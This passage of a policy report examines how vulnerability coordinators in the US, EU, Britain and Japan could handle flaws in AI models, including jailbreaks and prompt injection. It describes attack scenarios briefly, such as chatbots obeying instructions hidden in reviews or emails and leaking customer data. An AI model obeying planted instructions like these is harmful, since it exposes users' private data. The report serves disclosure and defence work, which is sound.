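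The missing connection could cause trouble even for an ordinary bug. Suppose a researcher reports the model-server flaw to CERT/CC, which plans to publish after 45 days. A week later, a bank's AI scanner finds the same flaw, and the bank reports it to Gold Eagle. If the two operations don't compare cases, the server's maintainers get two reports and perhaps two proposed patches. CERT/CC might also publish while Gold Eagle's engineers are still asking companies to keep the flaw quiet. The administration set up Gold Eagle to prevent duplicate work, but Gold Eagle would need to exchange information with CERT/CC to do that.

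CISA's argument for keeping reports together has become harder to apply to its own arrangements. CISA and CERT/CC shared a platform in 2023, but they are now separating their cases, and the Treasury has a third collection.

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Ranking flaws would be useful because teams now receive so many reports. It might also draw attention further away from jailbreaks, since a list ordered by the urgency of patches has no natural place for flaws that can't be patched.

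### New guidance from CISA

CISA still works on ordinary vulnerability disclosure. On 15 July 2026, a day after Gold Eagle's launch, it published guidance with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, the Netherlands and Japan. According to Inside Privacy, the guidance advises software manufacturers and online service providers on setting up disclosure programmes and working with outside researchers. It encourages them to receive, assess and fix reported vulnerabilities transparently.

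The guidance is relevant to providers of hosted chatbots because they run online services. A company that followed it would at least have a working address for reports and someone to read them, which many AI companies lack. The company would still decide for itself whether to accept reports of jailbreaks.

Under the June order, CISA also had to issue directives to federal agencies. Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the directives would focus on fixing and managing vulnerabilities, though he gave no details. The order calls for CISA to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and expand the use of AI in defensive tools. The directives could make agencies patch their software faster, including AI software, but would not give CERT/CC any new authority over the companies that make models.

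### Money and staff

CERT/CC depends on CISA, which has lost people and influence. Roughly a third of the agency's staff left in 2025, and the administration proposed cutting its budget for the following year by almost $500 million. Under the June order, CISA is only one of the agencies that the Treasury must consult about the clearinghouse. By October, CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the government's latest AI security project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

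The clearest warning about funding came in April 2025, when MITRE's contract to run the CVE Program almost expired before CISA extended it. If it had lapsed, CERT/CC could still have published notes under its own VU# numbers. But security teams look flaws up by CVE identifier, so without new identifiers, a note on PandasAI or MS-Agent would have reached few people beyond readers of CERT/CC's website.

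The CVE Program survived and issued new rules in August 2026. CERT/CC kept publishing notes on AI products through 2025 and 2026, with no visible interruption. The notes can't show whether CERT/CC declined more cases or took longer over them, and neither CERT/CC nor CISA seems to have published how the cuts affected its work.

Gold Eagle also looks unlikely to provide new money for handling model flaws. The White House said it would use the government's "existing authorities and resources", and the order makes all its tasks subject to available funding. One provision requires the budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities. Such tools would probably lead to more reports of code bugs for coordinators, and the analysts who read them would still need funding.

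## Do national response teams outside the United States have a mandate over model flaws?

In the European Union and Japan, official rules name a body to receive vulnerability reports and one to contact the companies responsible. The rules cover software and online services in general, so they can apply to some flaws in AI products. Britain's cybersecurity agency has encouraged disclosure programmes for jailbreaks but expects AI developers to run them. None of these response teams can rule that a company's model is defective.

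A mandate can include up to three separate powers: receiving reports, coordinating the response and making binding decisions. Suppose someone finds that a travel company's chatbot obeys instructions hidden in hotel reviews and reveals other customers' bookings. A team that can receive reports can accept and record this one. If it can also coordinate, it finds the right person at the company, passes on the evidence and negotiates a publication date. A body that can make binding decisions can rule that the chatbot breaks a legal standard and order the company to change or withdraw it. CERT/CC receives reports and coordinates, but it can't give orders to vendors.

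### The EU's disclosure coordinators

NIS2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity directive, requires each member state to choose one of its CSIRTs to coordinate vulnerability disclosure (text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 12 Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and a European vulnerability database*). The chosen team acts as a "trusted intermediary" between the person who reports a flaw and the company that makes the product or provides the service. Either can ask it to step in. Its tasks include contacting the organisations concerned, helping the reporter and negotiating the disclosure timetable.

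The European coordinators have a legal duty to make sure that someone follows up a reported vulnerability, and people must be able to report to them anonymously. CERT/CC does much the same work, but it may decline a valid report because it is short of staff, so a finder has a firmer claim to help in Europe. The European duty doesn't extend to the company, which can still ignore the coordinator.

The directive's definition of a vulnerability could cover flaws in models. It includes any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a technology product or service that a cyber threat can exploit, according to Springlex's *Article 12 Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and a European vulnerability database*. A hosted chatbot is such a service. A model's tendency to follow planted instructions fits the word "susceptibility", even if no line of code is faulty.

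Mistral AI, one of the companies in CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak case, is French. Under NIS2, the finder of such a jailbreak could ask a European coordinator to contact Mistral. If the flaw could seriously affect organisations in several member states, the coordinators in those states would have to cooperate. That could help with a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), an academic paper on the new EU rules, points out that networks of CSIRTs have often overcome obstacles that stopped more political organisations.

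An EU directive takes effect through national laws, so the details and pace vary by country. ENISA's *CVD Policy*, a page from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes each country's arrangements. Greece has named the CSIRT of its National Cybersecurity Authority as coordinator, but the authority was still drafting the detailed rules. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security is easy to reach through a portal that accepts anonymous reports, but this doesn't settle how it would treat a jailbreak.

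NIS2 also requires ENISA to run a European vulnerability database. When no patch exists, an entry should include advice on reducing the risk. This suits model flaws better than a database built around patches, because the advice may be all a user can act on.

### Companies must report exploited flaws

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to response teams. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a page from the Irish cybersecurity agency, confirms that the duty has begun. The duty also covers products already on sale, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary.

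The manufacturer has to notify the coordinating CSIRT and ENISA at the same time, under the text in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024). There are three deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available

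The last deadline could cause problems when the flaw is in a model. If a developer can neither retrain the model nor find a filter that works, the 14 days never begin, and the CSIRT may wait indefinitely for a final report. A developer that adds a weak filter may have to send the final report while a slightly reworded version of the attack still works.

Manufacturers submit all this through one website. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that they choose the CSIRT based on where their main establishment is, and that this CSIRT then passes the information on. An AI company whose main EU office is in Dublin would normally report to the Irish team, even if the attack happened in Spain. A few national teams could therefore receive most of the reports about the largest chatbots.

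A finder can't rely on these reports to alert the CSIRT to a flaw, because the manufacturer first decides whether the law covers it. If the manufacturer considers the flaw a content problem, the CSIRT may never hear about it. The companies that exclude jailbreaks from their security channels seem likely to take that view.

### Which AI services count as products?

The Act covers "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software, including any remote processing they depend on. The European Commission published guidance on what that term covers in July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the national authorities that check products to follow it.

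Unlike an app installed on a phone, a web application used only in a browser is not a product unless it supports a product's functions, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. Remote processing has a separate test with three conditions, according to Sorena's *Remote data processing solutions*, a vendor's summary of the March 2026 draft guidance. The processing must happen at a distance, the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer must have designed the software or had it developed under its own responsibility.

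Applying these rules to AI gives some odd results:

| How people use the model | Does the Act apply? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer's own phone app, which sends questions to the developer's servers | Yes, to the app and the servers | The app can't answer without the servers |
| A chatbot available only in a browser | Usually not | It is a website that supports no product |
| A security camera with a detection model inside | Yes | The camera is a hardware product |
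| An app that buys its answers from another company's model | Yes for the app, probably not for the model | The app's maker didn't design the model |
| A downloaded file of model parameters | Unclear | The Act defines software as computer code, and the file consists mostly of numbers |

These answers are inferences from the general rules. The same weakness in the same model could fall under the Act for one company but not for another. The big chatbots have phone apps, so the servers behind them probably count as part of a product. A developer could not easily avoid the Act by arguing that the attacker used a browser, because the same model also answers the app's users.

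Sorena reports that the draft guidance says remote processing can fall under the Act even if it doesn't support the product's main purpose. For example, a camera might detect people by itself but send clips to its maker's servers, where a language model writes a short description of each one. The camera would still work as a camera without the descriptions, but they are one of its functions, so the language model would fall under the Act if the camera's maker had developed it.

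The fourth row of the table may matter most, because many companies build on a model they buy. Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act*, which summarises the Commission's answers to common questions, says that a standalone online service that a manufacturer isn't responsible for is not itself a product. If attackers exploited a bought-in model, the company that built on it might have to report the effect on its own product. The model's developer might have no duty to report anything unless it also sold a product that used the model.

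### Is a jailbreak an actively exploited vulnerability?

A manufacturer must report a jailbreak only if it is a vulnerability and someone is actively exploiting it.

The official text of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), defines a vulnerability in the same words as NIS2 but limits it to products with digital elements. Both laws use the definition of "cyber threat" from an earlier regulation, which covers any event or action that could harm computer systems, their users "and other persons".

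Jailbreaking a chatbot to write a phishing email probably meets this definition. The chatbot was susceptible to the attacker's wording, and the email could harm its recipient and the recipient's computer. Google's argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's session would do little to rule this out, because the definition covers harm to people who never used the chatbot.

Instructions for making a weapon are harder to classify because they could harm other people but not necessarily any computer system. Whether they fall within the definition depends on whether "and" means that a threat must be able to harm all three, or whether harm to any one of them is enough. Advice on how to poison someone raises the same question. A CSIRT that handles only cybersecurity would have good reason to prefer the first, narrower reading.

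The test for active exploitation is stricter. As the security company Compass Security points out, there must be reliable evidence. Under the Act, that evidence must show that a malicious person exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. A chatbot's servers usually belong to its developer, who could argue that a paying customer had permission to use the system. A regulator could reply that the terms of service forbade using it that way.

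The Act's introductory text slightly strengthens the developer's position. It describes active exploitation as a security breach that affects users or other people, and it excludes flaws that people find through good-faith testing. So David Kuszmar's discovery of the Inception jailbreak would not have triggered the duty by itself, no matter how many chatbots the jailbreak worked on.

Other attacks on models pass both tests more easily. For example, when the email assistant follows hidden instructions and sends a company's customer list to a stranger, the leak is a security breach that the company did not allow. If the assistant is part of a covered product, its developer must send an early warning within 24 hours of having reliable evidence of the theft.

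The law also fits the security camera case well. A burglar wears the printed T-shirt that hides people from the camera's detection model, and the camera raises no alarm. The shop owner whose camera it is gave no permission for this, and the recording may show what the burglar did, so the manufacturer would probably have to report it. CERT/CC could not name a vendor in its 2020 note on adversarial examples, but the law identifies a responsible company and sets a deadline.

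The Act therefore covers flaws in model behaviour in some circumstances, although its definition was not written specifically for jailbreaks. The case for coverage is strongest when an attacker defeats a model in someone else's system, and much weaker when a user persuades a chatbot to break its developer's rules. The Commission could settle the question by including an example in its guidance.

### Who can order a change?

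National market surveillance authorities, not the CSIRTs that receive reports under the Act, decide whether a product is lawful. The authorities will be able to investigate products and order manufacturers to correct, withdraw or recall them. CSIRTs have to give them the information they need. Most of the Act, including these powers, applies only from 11 December 2027, so CSIRTs are now receiving reports that the authorities can't yet act on under the Act.

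The Act's introductory text on high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, gives data poisoning and adversarial attacks as examples of "AI specific vulnerabilities". An authority could cite this passage to justify treating an adversarial example as a security flaw. The passage would be weaker support for treating a jailbreak of a general chatbot as one, because such a chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system.

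The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and fine a provider that refuses. This is closer than anything in NIS2 to a power to decide that a model is defective, but response teams don't have it.

A jailbreak could therefore involve three public bodies in Europe. A CSIRT might pass a finder's report to the developer, a market surveillance authority might examine the developer's phone app, and the Commission might examine the model. A finder who wants a quick answer should probably still begin with the CSIRT, because its job is to mediate between finders and companies. Forcing the company to act would take the market surveillance authority or the Commission.

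### Britain encourages developers to take reports

NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act don't apply to Britain's national authorities. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) discussed whether vulnerability disclosure could work for AI safeguards in a joint blog post, *From bugs to bypasses*. Unlike CISA's 2023 roadmap, the post deals directly with jailbreaks.

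The safeguards the British agencies had in mind include training a model to refuse requests, making it unlearn dangerous knowledge, and adding separate filters. A passage quoted in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) lists three ways to get past them: jailbreaking, indirect prompt injection, and agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of what an AI agent does. The agencies could therefore discuss all three without first settling whether each one is a "vulnerability".

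The two authors were Kate S, who leads the NCSC's research on AI security, and Robert Kirk, a scientist at the AI Security Institute. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they argued that outside testers could help developers keep safeguards effective after release. They also said disclosure programmes might encourage companies to work together, involve more of the security community and give researchers practice.

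They attached several conditions. A developer should already have good basic security, because otherwise it may mishandle reports. It should look for weaknesses itself and deal with what it finds before inviting outsiders. It should also define clearly what counts as a successful bypass, to prevent some disputes over test results.

Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing. An ID could be very useful if it let the developer find the exact conversation in its records, along with the model version and settings.

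Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies began with the NCSC's toolkit for ordinary vulnerability disclosure. They also drew on the AI Security Institute's experience of helping to judge a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. They distinguished programmes that pay for bypasses from those that only accept reports. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Rowe that people should take bypasses seriously but that disclosure alone would not be enough.

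The agencies warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They also left questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a company will use the model, and how to handle attacks that work on several models.

The agencies broadly supported inviting the public to look for bypasses, the results of which could still be kept private for a while. They asked how public and open such programmes should be, and they did not recommend that finders publish working jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, which refers to support for "public disclosure", therefore somewhat overstates their position.

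Their advice is for developers and gives the NCSC no new role in individual cases. According to its public page, *Vulnerability Reporting*, the NCSC accepts reports about British government online services when the finder can't reach the owner, and about its own website. Trendall (2024), in *Cabinet Office signs up cyber security firm to assess vulnerabilities*, reported that the service for government systems, which the NCSC had run as a trial, was moving to a new Government Cyber Coordination Centre. Researchers were reporting hundreds of flaws a year.

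The new centre accepts reports on behalf of government bodies that a finder couldn't reach, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *Vulnerability Reporting Service*. If a government department's chatbot revealed people's tax details, the centre would have a clear reason to step in, and the department could switch the chatbot off or limit the data it can read. A jailbreak of a commercial chatbot doesn't fit this service. The NCSC might still help informally, but it hasn't published a promise to do so.

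### Japan's two routes for reports

Japan has run a national scheme for vulnerability reports since July 2004. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) receives the reports, and a separate organisation, JPCERT/CC, coordinates with software developers. Together they run Japan Vulnerability Notes (JVN), a website that publishes the results. The scheme is based on a notice from the economy ministry, which has revised the rules several times, most recently in 2024.

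According to IPA's summary of the guidelines, *情報セキュリティ早期警戒パートナーシップの紹介*, the scheme takes reports about software products used in Japan and about web applications whose visitors are mainly from Japan, such as sites in Japanese or with a ".jp" address. The flaw must be able to affect the general public or a large number of people.

An AI product could enter the scheme by either route. JPCERT/CC would report a bug in a program for running models to the program's developer, as it would for any other software. If a chatbot on a Japanese shop's website revealed other customers' orders, IPA would contact the shop as the operator of a web application. A global chatbot used in many languages fits the web route less clearly, though its phone app might count as a software product.

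The route affects who decides whether the flaw is real. For software products, the developer decides. For websites, IPA and the website's operator make that judgement. IPA's *情報システム等の脆弱性情報の取扱いに関する研究会* (2026), a report by the study group that reviews the scheme, gives the totals up to the end of 2025:

| | Software products | Websites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports received | 6,392 | 13,467 |
| Rejected as outside the scheme | 621 | 296 |
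| Judged not to be a vulnerability | 150 | 830 |
| Published (software) or fixed (websites) | 3,116 | 8,891 |

Developers rejected about 2.6% of the software reports that the scheme had accepted, so their rejections have been uncommon in its usual work. IPA and the operators rejected 6.3% of the website reports. The difference doesn't mean that developers are more lenient, because the two groups of reports concern different problems and 2,465 software cases were still open.

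CERT/CC published its note on the Inception jailbreak despite DeepSeek's objection. In Japan, the same objection from a developer could end the case under the heading "not a vulnerability". A finder who expected this might have more reason to report a jailbreak to CERT/CC.

The scheme can publish a flaw without the developer's help only when nobody can reach the developer. A committee then decides whether publication is appropriate, and it has approved this in 38 cases. This power allows the scheme to warn the public but not to order changes. It would rarely apply to large AI companies, which are easy to find even when they don't answer questions about jailbreaks.

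Japan usually takes longer to publish reports of software flaws than the 45 days in CERT/CC's rule. Only 28% of the published reports from finders and developers in Japan came out within 45 days of acceptance. Reports about models could take even longer, because fixes are harder to test.

JVN also publishes flaws that foreign response teams pass to JPCERT/CC. By the end of 2025 it had published 3,707 of these, more than the 3,116 from the domestic scheme. A report of a flaw in a foreign company's model could therefore reach Japanese users through CERT/CC, without anyone in Japan having to coordinate the case.

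### Has Japan reviewed the scheme for AI?

IPA's study group has discussed the scheme's future, but its 2026 report doesn't list flaws in AI models among the open issues. The report mentions generative AI mainly as a tool that developers use to write code, create tests and review their work. Developers told the group they worried about unexpected bugs in the resulting code and about staff who lacked the skills to check it.

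Some of the group's broader questions are still relevant to models. At its September 2025 meeting, summarised in IPA's *2025年度 情報システム等の脆弱性情報の取扱いに関する研究会 第1回会合 開催結果概要* (2025), members said that ideas about vulnerabilities had changed since 2004 and wanted the group to consider this when discussing the scheme's future. They may have been thinking of cloud services or supply chains as much as AI.

In December the group discussed when a reported flaw becomes a recognised vulnerability, who decides, and where verification belongs in the process. A new cybersecurity law, which changes how the government receives vulnerability information, had made these questions urgent. The current rules are based on the assumption that IPA will accept any report that contains the required information, according to IPA's *2025年度 情報システム等の脆弱性情報の取扱いに関する研究会 第2回会合 開催結果概要* (2025).

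The answers would matter for a jailbreak that works only some of the time. If the government recognises a flaw as soon as a complete report arrives, it could receive many untested claims. If it waits for verification, someone has to decide how many tries are enough to verify the flaw. The group plans to revise the scheme's guidelines by about the end of the 2026 financial year, so it could still add advice on AI.

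Another part of the Japanese government is working on AI incidents. In May 2026 Kazuaki Nimura of the Japan AI Safety Institute presented a proposed AI Incident Response System, which would extend cybersecurity incident response to AI systems. The slides, *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), also list a post for Nimura at IPA, so the people involved have a close connection to the agency that receives vulnerability reports. But incident response usually begins after something has gone wrong, so someone who finds a jailbreak that hasn't been used would still need a vulnerability scheme that accepts it.

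### The powers compared

| Place | Receive reports | Coordinate with companies | Decide that a model is defective | Public case about model behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Yes, the designated CSIRTs under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, under NIS2 | Not the CSIRTs; market surveillance authorities for products, the Commission for general-purpose models | Not examined |
| Britain | Yes, for government online services | Yes, for government systems whose owners don't respond | No such power in the NCSC's advice or the government reporting service | Not examined |
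| Japan | Yes, IPA under a ministry notice | Yes, JPCERT/CC for software products and IPA for websites | No; developers judge reports about software, and IPA and operators judge those about websites | Not examined |
| United States (CERT/CC) | Yes, under its own policy | Yes | No | Two notes on jailbreaks in 2025 |

These teams were not examined, so they may have handled such cases, publicly or in private. The same is true of the French, Dutch, Korean, Indian and Singaporean teams. Uzbekistan's national team, UZCERT, warned its readers about the Time Bandit jailbreak, which shows that a response team can warn the public about a jailbreak without coordinating the case itself.

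The EU has the firmest legal basis for helping someone who finds a flaw in a model, because NIS2 covers hosted services and requires a named team to act on reports. A European who reports a prompt injection that leaks data has a strong case for that team's help. The case for a jailbreak is reasonable, but it depends on how broadly the team interprets "cyber threat".
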